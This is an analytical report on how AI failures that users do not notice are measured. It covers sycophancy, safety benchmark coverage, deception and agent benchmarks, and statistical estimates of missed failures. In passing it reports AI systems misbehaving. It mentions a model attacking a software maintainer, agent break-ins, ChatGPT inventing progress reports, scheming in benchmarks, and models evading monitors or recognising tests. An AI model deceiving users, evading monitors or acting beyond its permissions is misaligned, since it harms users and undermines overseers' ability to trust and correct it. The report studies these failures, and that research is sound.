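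This time OpenAI checked for a side effect, and reported that the warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic than before in its internal tests. This suggests that it had learned something from April. However, it defined sycophancy in the announcement as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". This covers the kind that people notice and dislike but leaves out uncritical agreement, which bothered readers less in Rehani and colleagues' study. The internal tests may have been broader than the definition.

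More recent evidence suggests that a model can be both kind and firm. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement or support. It scored sycophancy separately from coldness, which includes ignoring the user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed on sycophancy in 26–64% of the relevant conversations, while seven of the eight failed on coldness in no more than 5.5%. We would expect this pattern if developers had responded more to complaints about coldness than to sycophancy, but other explanations are possible, and the researchers had selected difficult scenarios.

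When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell by 24 to 57 percentage points, but coldness increased in every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A company that measured only sycophancy would have called this a success, then faced complaints like those that followed GPT-5. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models tested without making them colder. The researchers wrote that prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

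### How quickly companies fix silent faults

It is hard to find a silent fault in a consumer chatbot that a company demonstrably fixed in eight days, partly because silent faults rarely have a known starting date. On 16 September 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's search feature now hallucinated less. The update addressed silent errors, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement when it had found them or how long they had affected users.

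OpenAI's update on emotional distress allows a rough comparison. On 3 October, eight weeks after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant that was better at recognising signs of distress. Missing those signs is often a silent failure, because someone in crisis may not realise that the chatbot has missed them. The wait was longer than for the friendlier personality, but that doesn't prove neglect. Mental health experts guided the work, which was probably harder, and OpenAI had already been sending some conversations involving distress to its reasoning models.

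Other silent faults took longer to find or fix. The Copilot flaw took nearly five months to fix, and the first break-in by one of Anthropic's models took about seven months to discover. The closest case in speed was the misconduct by the UK AI Security Institute's agents, which its security team noticed within about three days.

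## What safety benchmarks cover and leave out

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks, with a fixed way of scoring the answers, for comparing models. Anyone can examine a benchmark, but outsiders know about most companies' internal tests only from what the companies publish. If safety testing concentrates on tone and toxicity, a count of what benchmarks measure should show it.

### 195,000 questions and the EU code of practice

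The EU's AI Act comes with a code of practice for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that matter for large-scale risks, such as the ability to evade human oversight and the tendency to hallucinate. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many benchmark questions test each one.

The researchers looked up which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google report using, and left out tests of pure coding or mathematics. They chose five of the rest and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with every capability and tendency it tests. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa = 0.75 for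 capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies).

The table shows some of the results. The larger numbers are rounded because the paper's totals differ slightly from place to place.

| Capability or tendency | Questions | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 105,000 | MMLU |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,000 | BBQ |
| Unreliable performance | 36,000 | MMLU |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | MMLU |
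| Offensive hacking | 31 | MMLU |
| Seeking power or resisting control | 15 | Humanity's Last Exam |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | MMLU |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | – |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | – |
| Automated AI research | 0 | – |

One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96.4% of the questions on bias. Prandi and colleagues think the overall pattern reflects the history of AI safety, which dealt with observable failures such as bias and misinformation long before highly autonomous models existed.

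Hallucination has by far the most questions in the table, but this doesn't show that benchmarks test subtle errors well, because about 89,000 of those questions are ordinary knowledge questions from MMLU. One might ask which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offer four choices. A model that picks the wrong one is counted as hallucinating, although it may just not know the answer. The question doesn't test whether the model would invent a reference in a long answer or admit that it was unsure. Only TruthfulQA, which supplies 738 of the hallucination questions, was designed to draw out falsehoods. Without MMLU, the total for hallucination falls to about 18,000, a third of the total for bias.

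The 813 questions on misalignment are also less relevant than they sound, because most test knowledge of ethical theories. A model can give the right answer and still act against it, as Mythos 5 did when it described its attack on a software maintainer as harmful and then went ahead with it.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. The AI judge labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, and the same number as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It is hard to see how so many expert exam questions could reveal harmful tendencies.

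The zeros are more reliable, since even this generous labelling produced no matches there. But they apply only to these six benchmarks, most of which test knowledge or reasoning. Prandi and colleagues left out the confidential evaluations that companies commission from organisations such as METR, arguing that these aren't part of any standard public record.

The study also can't show whether toxicity gets too much attention. The code's list has no category for it, and there are no toxicity tests among the six benchmarks or among the 23 that the paper lists as the most used by the five companies.

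### Toxicity and bias

Reviews of safety benchmarks come closer to testing the claim. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks that the designers specified in advance, such as toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The 170 also include MedHALT, a test of medical hallucination, so the 81% doesn't measure how much testing concerns toxicity.

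*SafetyPrompts* (2024), an earlier review, sorted safety datasets by purpose. It counted 33 on social bias, 25 that each covered one other aspect of safety, and 53 that covered several aspects. The earliest datasets were mostly about bias. Toxicity has no category of its own there either. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers can't always distinguish toxicity from social bias because the underlying concerns are closely linked.

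People often don't notice bias that affects them. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down CVs with women's names. Each applicant sees only her own rejection. To discover the bias, someone has to send in CVs that differ only in the name and compare the results. If complaints determined what was tested, we would expect far fewer tests of this kind.

Bias tests are easy to score. BBQ asks a question about a situation without giving enough information to answer it, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype instead of answering "can't tell". Scoring the answer requires no judgment about discrimination, so a program can do it.

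### One wrong answer written three ways

A benchmark can cover a subject and still miss most of the ways an answer can mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks for deception, which it defines as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. The definition doesn't require intent, so it includes hallucination and sycophancy.

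They distinguish three mechanisms. Fabrication is stating something false. Omission is leaving out relevant information, such as a warning. The third, which they call pragmatic distortion, is saying something true in a way that misleads. The woman who asked whether she could take an SSRI with ibuprofen could have received any of these answers:

| Mechanism | Answer | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
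| Fabrication | "There are no known interactions between the two." | A drug reference |
| Omission | "Take the ibuprofen with food. The SSRI may need a few weeks to work." | A list of warnings that the answer should include |
| Misleading true statement | "Plenty of people take both, and most never have a serious bleed." | Evidence of what readers conclude from it |

All three could leave her believing that the combination adds no risk, but a fact-checker would find nothing false in the second or third.

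Shi and colleagues report that all 50 benchmarks test fabrication, nine test omission and three touch on misleading true statements. The figure for fabrication should probably be 49, because their full list marks one benchmark, AbstentionBench, as testing only omission. The three that touch on misleading true statements are about a social deduction game, social sycophancy and unethical persuasion, and such statements are not the main subject of any of them.

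The study of marketing staff suggested that people are also poor at noticing omissions, so benchmarks do little to catch the ones users miss.

Few tests measure whether a model declines to answer questions that have no good answer, such as those that rest on a false premise. AbstentionBench does, and it shows that training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers may have discouraged models from recognising unanswerable questions.

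The benchmarks also differ in whom the model might deceive. Users are the target in 76% of the benchmarks, the people or systems evaluating the model in 16%, and its developers or the training process in 6%. The last two groups matter out of proportion to their share, because a model that can deceive its evaluators can make all its other scores misleading.

But these percentages depend on the survey's broad definition of deception. It counts a dozen tests of factual accuracy as deception benchmarks, and such tests naturally concern what the model tells users. Of the 19 benchmarks listed as studying strategic deception, nine concern evaluators or developers, so researchers studying strategic behaviour have not neglected these groups.

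### Benchmarks for agents

Agents can do damage through their actions as well as their words. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found two safety benchmarks for agents from 2023 and a total of 40 by March 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. They deliberately excluded toxicity tests from this count.

Nine of the 40 focus on risks from interactions between several agents, seven on agents' memory, six on autonomy and loss of control, and six on privacy. Some of these fill gaps that Prandi and colleagues found. RepliBench tests whether an agent can copy itself to other computers, and SHADE-Arena tests whether it can carry out a harmful task while appearing harmless to a monitor.

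No benchmark makes robustness its main subject, although seven touch on it. Robustness here includes whether an agent acts on something it has hallucinated, whether one mistake spreads through a long plan, and whether the agent behaves the same way when someone rewords the request. An agent that sends money to an account number it invented has made a subtle error with immediate consequences. Public benchmarks for agents have more tests of deliberate sabotage than of ordinary mistakes like this. By contrast, the six benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' study have many factual questions but none on evading oversight.

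Li and colleagues warn that benchmarks cover a risk less thoroughly than their number suggests. All six benchmarks that deal only with memory test attacks, such as planting false information for the agent to retrieve later. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space, though this happens without an attacker and has led real agents to take destructive actions.

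A test's results also depend on where it checks for failures. AgentLeak, which measures privacy leaks in groups of agents, found that checking only the final output missed 41.7% of the violations. The missed violations were in places such as messages between agents, which a user would have little reason to read.

A good result on one benchmark is also a weak predictor of the result on another. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (Kendall's W = 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement). Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules to meet a target least often, at 12%, but on another benchmark it followed every malicious instruction hidden in its data. Grok 4.20 broke rules most often, at 67%, but did best against the hidden instructions, following 40% of them. The comparison is limited because one of the four benchmarks gave ten of the twelve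 models a score of zero, so it could hardly rank them.

### Failures that are cheap to check

The evidence suggests that benchmarks favour failures that produce wrong outputs a fixed rule can recognise, whether or not users would notice them. These failures include overt toxicity, wrong exam answers and stereotyped guesses. Many contextual leaks also qualify, because a program can check whether a message contains a forbidden detail. Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 28 score results with fixed rules. The evidence doesn't show that toxicity tests have crowded out tests of truth.

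Such tests take little human effort because people do the judging once or not at all, and nobody has to read the model's answers. MMLU reuses exam questions that already have an answer key. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020, has a model continue a piece of text and sends the result to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer.

Testing for omissions takes more expert time than testing for visible failures. If two doctors each spent ten minutes per question listing the warnings an answer must contain, a thousand questions would take them a combined 333 hours. They could reuse the lists but would have to update them as medical advice changed. To test for misleading true statements, testers may also have to show answers to readers and ask what they believe afterward.

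Strategic behaviour is even harder to detect, because the output alone doesn't reveal it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, have learned to agree with users, or be trying to keep the user engaged, and its output would be the same in each case. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary what the model stands to gain, check that it can give the right answer and, if possible, examine its reasoning. Small details can also change the results. In one of the agent benchmarks, removing a single tool reduced the scheming rate from 59% to 3%.

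AI judges lower the cost of marking, but they have some of the same weaknesses as fixed rules. Yu and colleagues used one to assess chatbots' replies to teenagers in distress. It gave the same rating as an expert on 77% of a sample of 30, and they mostly disagreed when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words. A judge with that weakness would probably also miss statements that are true but misleading.

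### Why the number of questions says little about effort

Some questions take much more work to produce than others, so the number of questions is a poor measure of attention or funding. A researcher can produce thousands of bias questions from a few templates by changing the group each one mentions. Each of RepliBench's 86 tasks has to give an agent something realistic to do, such as obtaining a server, but adding them all to Prandi and colleagues' collection would raise the total by 0.04%. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins would add no questions. None of these surveys counted money or staff time.

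Extra questions may also add little information. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. More questions of the same kind can also miss the same problem. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English and got no unsafe answers. The same requests in five other languages produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375. An AI model marked the answers and native speakers did not check its marks, so the exact rate is uncertain, but more English prompts would not have revealed the unsafe answers in other languages.

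The number of questions in a benchmark doesn't show whether a company acts on the results. Some tests generally don't block a launch, as was the case with OpenAI's deception tests at the time of the GPT-4o update. Even a test that can block a launch may miss the behaviour that matters. Standard toxicity and sycophancy tests, for example, failed to detect that some models had learned to manipulate a small minority of users.

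## Estimating the failures that nobody reported

A benchmark score doesn't measure how often a model fails its users, because researchers chose the questions. To estimate that, a company has to search real conversations for failures and then allow for the ones its search missed. Statisticians developed most of the methods for this outside AI, to count cases of disease, wild animals and software faults.

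### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to draw conversations at random, whether or not anyone complained, and have a checker look for failures. The checker can be a person or an AI judge, and either will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, which is another name for its detection rate. Its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it correctly passes. If π is the true prevalence, then

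flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Here the left-hand term counts the failures it caught and the right-hand term counts its false alarms. Solving for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97% flags 8% of 10,000 conversations. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.05/0.67, or about 7.5%, which is roughly 746 conversations. The judge caught 522 of these failures, missed 224, and flagged 278 sound conversations.

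The raw figure of 8% is close to the truth only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If the company improves its assistant and the flagged share falls to 3.5%, the raw figure will have dropped by a little over half, but the corrected prevalence will have dropped by 90%, to 0.75%.

To learn the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the company needs experts to label some conversations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to carry the uncertainty in those labels through to the final estimate. If the experts had labelled 100 failures and 100 sound conversations, the large-sample version of the paper's 95% interval would run from 2.7% to 12.3%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all conversations are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Labelling 900 sound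 conversations instead of 100 would narrow the interval to between 5.5% and 9.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to work out the best mix of failures and sound conversations to label.

### Hospital records and voluntary reports

Hospitals have measured how much they miss when they rely on staff to report problems. *'Global Trigger Tool'* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm from medical care among 795 patients at three large American hospitals. In one method, trained reviewers searched each patient's records for clues, such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and investigated each one. A doctor then checked their conclusions.

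The three methods together found 393 harmful events. Record review accounted for 354, an automatic check of discharge codes for 35, and voluntary reports for 4. The voluntary reports included none of the eight events involving a death.

At one hospital, a separate team examined everything on file about the same patients to provide a standard for comparison. By that standard, record review identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed and wrongly flagged none of the others. The discharge codes identified 5.8% of the harmed patients and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others.

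The correction formula is almost useless with a checker as weak as the discharge codes. Its denominator is only 0.043, so small chance differences in the share of patients flagged would greatly change the estimate. If a third of patients had suffered harm, the codes would flag about 2.9% of all patients. A flagged share of 2.5% would give an estimate of 23%, and 3.3% would give 42%.

Even record review misses harm that nobody wrote down. Classen and colleagues counted events without judging whether they were preventable, which partly explains why they found more harm than earlier studies did. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the record-review method and partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

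A later government review found a smaller gap. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems contained harmful events that an earlier federal review had identified. According to TechTarget, 49% of the events from October 2018 were missing, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. Hospitals had often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. An AI company could miss failures in the same way if it counted only breaches of its content policy, because a polite but wrong answer about ibuprofen might not breach that policy.

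### When the correction fails

The formula can't be used to estimate the number of failures when the checker flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however many failures there are.

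The AI judge attached to this agent had detected many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described faults in the customer's cart or in how the agent handled order confirmation. But the judge could score only intent, personalisation and "brand voice". It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, so faults that could lead to a wrong order were recorded as problems of tone. The gate did not use these scores, because its designers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. These figures come from one system, tested on conversations that over-represented difficult situations, so they may not apply elsewhere.

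The prevalence of rare failures is hard to estimate even when the checker is fairly good. If 0.1% of conversations contain a failure, the judge in the first example flags about 3.07% of conversations, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. The judge's true specificity is 97%. If the company thinks it is 97.1%, it will estimate a prevalence of 0.25%, and if it thinks it is 96.9%, the estimate falls below zero.

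This limit affected *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the researchers had to set the estimate to zero whenever the matched share was below 3.2%. One more mistake among the 94 pairs would have raised that threshold to 4.3%.

If a company calibrates its judge once and reuses the result for every new model, it can get the comparison between two models backwards. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this on a set of biology questions. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and reusing a single calibration made the less accurate model look better.

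The danger is greatest if training has made errors more convincing. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails in 7.5% of conversations, as the old one did, but the judge now catches 40% of the failures instead of 70%. The share of conversations it flags drops to 5.8%. With the old calibration, the formula gives a prevalence of 4.1%, and the company reports a large improvement that didn't happen. Experts have to label a new set of answers from each version to prevent this.

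### Planting known errors

At a prevalence of 7.5%, experts would have to read over 1,300 random conversations to collect 100 real failures for calibration. Planting errors is quicker. If reviewers catch c of k planted errors, their detection rate is about c/k, and

total failures ≈ confirmed real failures found / (c/k)

For example, a team plants 50 wrong drug answers in the transcripts its reviewers read, and the reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40%. The reviewers also flag 100 other answers, and experts confirm that 60 of these are real errors. The estimated total of real errors is 60/0.4 = 150, so the reviewers missed about 90. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method to evaluate an AI checker of published research. People checked the 316 possible mistakes it flagged, and the paper used 90 planted mistakes to estimate what share the checker would find.

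Human reviewers have also missed many planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which hundreds of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers each read papers with nine major errors added. They spotted about three or fewer on average.

The result depends heavily on which errors are planted. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The errors in an initial version were so basic that the AI models soon caught nearly all of them. Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information, such as an explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best of 11 systems then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and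 no system flagged the omission.

Catching more planted errors doesn't make a checker better overall if it also raises more false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for false alarms by including an unaltered copy of each paper. It also spreads 12 planted errors over three copies, because a paper crammed with mistakes would be unrealistic.

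Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model write 1,164 contradictions into AI research papers. People who examined 50 of them judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which may give a reviewer a clue that a real mistake wouldn't. Review systems also found fewer of the contradictions that were further from a paper's main claims.

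In the drug example, if reviewers catch 40% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones, the true total is 600 rather than 150. A team can reduce the risk of such an underestimate by planting copies of errors that models have made, but it can only copy errors that someone has already found.

### Comparing two incomplete searches

A company that doesn't plant failures can still estimate how many it missed if it searches the same conversations twice. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain that a low count from one inspector can mean either that defects are rare or that the inspector missed many of them. A low total of complaints is ambiguous in the same way. With a second, independent inspector, the company can estimate both the number of defects and the detection rates.

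Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a new catch carry marks. Suppose one search finds 120 failures, another finds 200, and 12 appear in both. The first search caught 12 of the 200 that the second one found, or 6%. If it caught 6% of all failures, there must be about 120/0.06 = 2,000. Chapman's formula adjusts this for small numbers:

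total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. Here it gives 121 × 201/13 − 1, or about 1,870. The searches saw 308 different failures, so about 1,560 remain unseen. With only 12 in common, the uncertainty is large, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 970 to 2,770.

The formula assumes that finding a failure in one search doesn't make it more or less likely to turn up in the other. Obvious failures break this assumption because both searches tend to find them. Suppose there are 2,000 failures, of which 100 are obvious and 1,900 subtle, and each search finds 80% of the obvious ones and 2% of the subtle ones. Each search finds 118 failures, and about 65 appear in both, so together they find 171. Chapman's formula would estimate the total at 214, and the company would believe it had found most of its failures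 when it had found 171 out of 2,000.

Estimating each kind of failure separately helps in principle, but only about one subtle failure would turn up in both of these searches, which is too few for a useful estimate.

In the coffee-ordering study, two people independently labelled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 17, which suggests they missed almost nothing. But both read the same transcripts with the same written guide, so they may well have overlooked the same defects.

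The opposite mistake occurs if the two searches look for different things. Complaints might reveal mostly insults, while an AI judge finds mostly factual errors. If the searches found 120 and 200 failures with none in common, the formula would give an estimate of 24,320 failures.

Matching failures across two searches can be difficult, for example if one team sees only anonymous totals. Gadrich and Katriel show that the totals can be enough if both inspectors examine the same items. They multiply the two inspectors' average defect counts per item, then divide by the covariance, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together from item to item. If the averages are 4 and 7 and the covariance is 2.8, each item has about 28/2.8 = 10 defects. This works only if defects occur at the same average rate in every item. Conversations vary widely in difficulty, which would increase the covariance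 and make the estimate too low.

### Counting actions that no log recorded

This problem also arises with AI agents because their logs can be incomplete. If an agent deletes a file and no log records it, a search of every transcript will still miss the deletion. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could count such actions.

In the live test, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while killing and restarting the programs that carried two kinds of activity log. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no record. The estimate compared the actions in either log with those visible in the system's final state, such as changed records and sent messages, while a separate ledger held the true count.

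The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs, mostly because of timing faults on the laptop. Counting the excluded runs as failures gives 269 of 300, or just under 90%, which is too close to the 90% target to show that the method met it. The typical error was about four actions in runs of 316 to 353.

The method needed a different kind of record to succeed. When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The same outage had removed records from both logs, so they matched each other even though both were incomplete.

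Four earlier studies used complete logs from which Theodoro deleted records in controlled ways. Some kinds of loss made the estimates badly wrong.

| Problem with the logs | Intervals that contained the true count |
|---|---|
| Losses a fifth more common for actions that leave no trace in the final state | 18.7% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% |
| A tool that runs many actions at once, which no log lists separately | 75.9% |

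In the worst case, the intervals were barely wider than usual, so an auditor would have had no warning. Theodoro therefore sets out six conditions that engineers have to check in the design of the system, since the estimate can't reveal whether they hold:

- no trusted counter already numbers every action
- auditors can match records of the same action exactly, for example by an ID
- at least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a whole batch at once
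- one record is of a different kind from the others, such as the final state
- that record shows the actions that the other logs lost together as often as it shows the rest
- the interval allows for losses in blocks

In conversations, two AI judges with similar training tend to miss the same failures, just as two logs that share an outage do. It would be better to pair one judge with a later check on what happened to the user.

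### Kinds of failure seen only once

A company about to release a model may also want to know how likely users are to meet a kind of failure that nobody has found yet. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies an old estimate from ecology to this question. If s kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once among n observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about s/n. Kinds seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, others were probably missed.

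Suppose reviewers examine 25,000 random conversations and find 500 failures of 40 kinds, 15 of which appear only once. The chance that the next conversation contains an unseen kind of failure is about 15/25,000, or 0.06%. If n counts only the 500 failures, s/n is 15/500, or 3%, which is the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas interpret s/n as a risk to users, but their model treats every observation as an encounter with some defect, so a company has to count the conversations without failures in n to get that risk.

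The estimate s/n is an upper bound only on average, so it can be lower than the true risk in any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 observations, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true risk averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 57% of samples.

The method needs observations of failures as they occur, not a list of filed reports. Bug trackers usually hold one entry per bug, however many people met it, so almost every kind of failure would look as if it had occurred once. With complaints, a company can estimate only how likely the next complaint is to be about something new. Even if ten thousand complaints contained no new kinds of failure, a kind that users can't see could still be uncounted. The estimate also applies only to the current version of a product. If a company stops its assistant from refusing medical questions,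 for example, users may start to meet wrong answers that the refusals had prevented.

The estimate largely misses rare but grave failures because it gives a fatal error the same weight as a spelling mistake. Suppose one conversation in a million leads someone to take a dangerous dose. A sample of 25,000 has about a 2.5% chance of including such a case. A service with a billion conversations a year would have about 1,000 such cases, but they would add 0.0001 percentage points to the estimated risk. A company could keep testing until the bound fell below its target without seeing such a case.

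### Starting from users' reactions

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used AI judges to look for unknown failures in real ChatGPT conversations. The judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this, and group similar problems together. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data.

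Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, which the user discovered only after running it. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Sheahan says the judges also found some problems that users did not seem to notice.

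As a judge, GPT-5 outperformed the older models o3 and o1 on a test set labelled by human experts, at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. But OpenAI had deliberately included more bad behaviour in this set than occurs in ordinary use, which makes a judge's flags look more reliable. If a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, about 96% of its flags are correct when half the conversations contain a violation, but only 19% are when one in a hundred does.

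Twice the usual rate is helpful for finding examples, but it leaves most violations outside the search if few conversations turn sour. If sentiment worsens in a share w of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, the share of all violations among them is

2w / (1 + w)

If w is 10% (an invented figure), this comes to 18%. Even a perfect judge that read only those conversations would miss the other 82%.

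To estimate prevalence, the company would also need a random sample of the conversations in which sentiment did not worsen. If sentiment worsened in 10% of conversations, and judges found violations in 4% of those and 2% of the others, the overall prevalence would be 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.2%.

The missing 82% would include many failures that please the user. The judge starts from a drop in the user's mood, which doesn't occur when someone enjoys having a bad business plan praised or has come to believe in a conspiracy with the assistant's encouragement. Potts and Sudhof avoided this problem in their study of ChatGPT conversations by having AI models read every sampled transcript, regardless of the user's reaction.

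Searching for users in a bad mood can also find failures that harm someone else, though partly by luck. In one case, ChatGPT helped a user who repeatedly tried to make a girl cry, and the judges found it because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. In another, it polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The judges examined that conversation only because the message itself expressed distress, so a calmer message would not have triggered the search.

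### Choosing a method for each kind of failure

Random audits are the best method for subtle errors, because experts can often establish the right answer and use it to measure an AI judge's sensitivity. Planted errors are a useful supplement if they include omissions, which AI reviewers and marketing staff both tended to miss. Capture-recapture is riskier here, because two reviewers are likely to find the same easy errors.

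An audit for sycophancy also has to draw conversations at random, or even look for unusually happy users, rather than start from complaints or worsening moods. The judge needs a firmer test than its own impression of the answer. It could resubmit a question about a quarrel, told from the other person's side, and check whether the assistant's advice reverses, much as some Reddit users do. Planted examples help calibrate the judge, but if their flattery is exaggerated, the judge's detection rate would look too high.

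For contextual leaks, auditors have to examine the messages and commands an agent sends, because the user's chat window may not show them. They can combine a program that searches outgoing messages for known private details with an AI judge that assesses whether each recipient should have received them. Both will probably find credit card numbers more easily than personal preferences, so the company should estimate leaks of each type of information separately. Disagreement about privacy norms makes the experts' labels uncertain, which limits all of these estimates.

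Strategic behaviour is the hardest to estimate. Serious cases can be too rare for a random sample, as they were in Anthropic's tests, where searching every transcript was more useful. Testing a monitor on known incidents and deliberately planted misconduct can show how much it misses. Records that the agent can't alter, such as network traffic, could reveal actions missing from its own logs, but no agent in Theodoro's live test was trying to hide anything. If a model recognises tests, a sample of its test runs doesn't represent its real work, and none of these formulas can correct for that. The company also has to audit real work, using records that don't depend on the model's own account.

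## Scores and release rules that do not reward silence

A company can estimate its hidden failures well and still promote the people who reduce complaints. The estimates change what engineers work on only if scores, promotions and launch decisions depend on them. Once they do, staff benefit from making the estimates look better, and training can push a model to do the same.

### Weighting failures by how hard they are to detect

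Car makers and other manufacturers often rank possible faults by a method called failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers give each fault three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply them. A company might score two of its assistant's failures like this:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
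| Rude reply | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Private data sent to the wrong person | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |

Severity and occurrence alone would give the two nearly equal scores, 15 and 16. Including the third score ranks the leak far higher, whereas a count of complaints would rank the rude replies first.

Multiplying the scores is hard to justify because they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, two failures that are equally hard to detect might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 and 8 × 2 × 5 = 80. If the severity of 4 stands for a wasted afternoon and the 8 for a hospital stay, most people would deal with the second failure first, even though its product is lower.

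AI safety benchmarks have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In their own test of replies to teenagers in distress, they used expert judgment to convert a clinical scale of 0 to 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The top level therefore counts ten times as much as level 1, rather than three times as much as on the original scale. The weights are still a matter of opinion, but they are explicit, so readers can dispute specific values.

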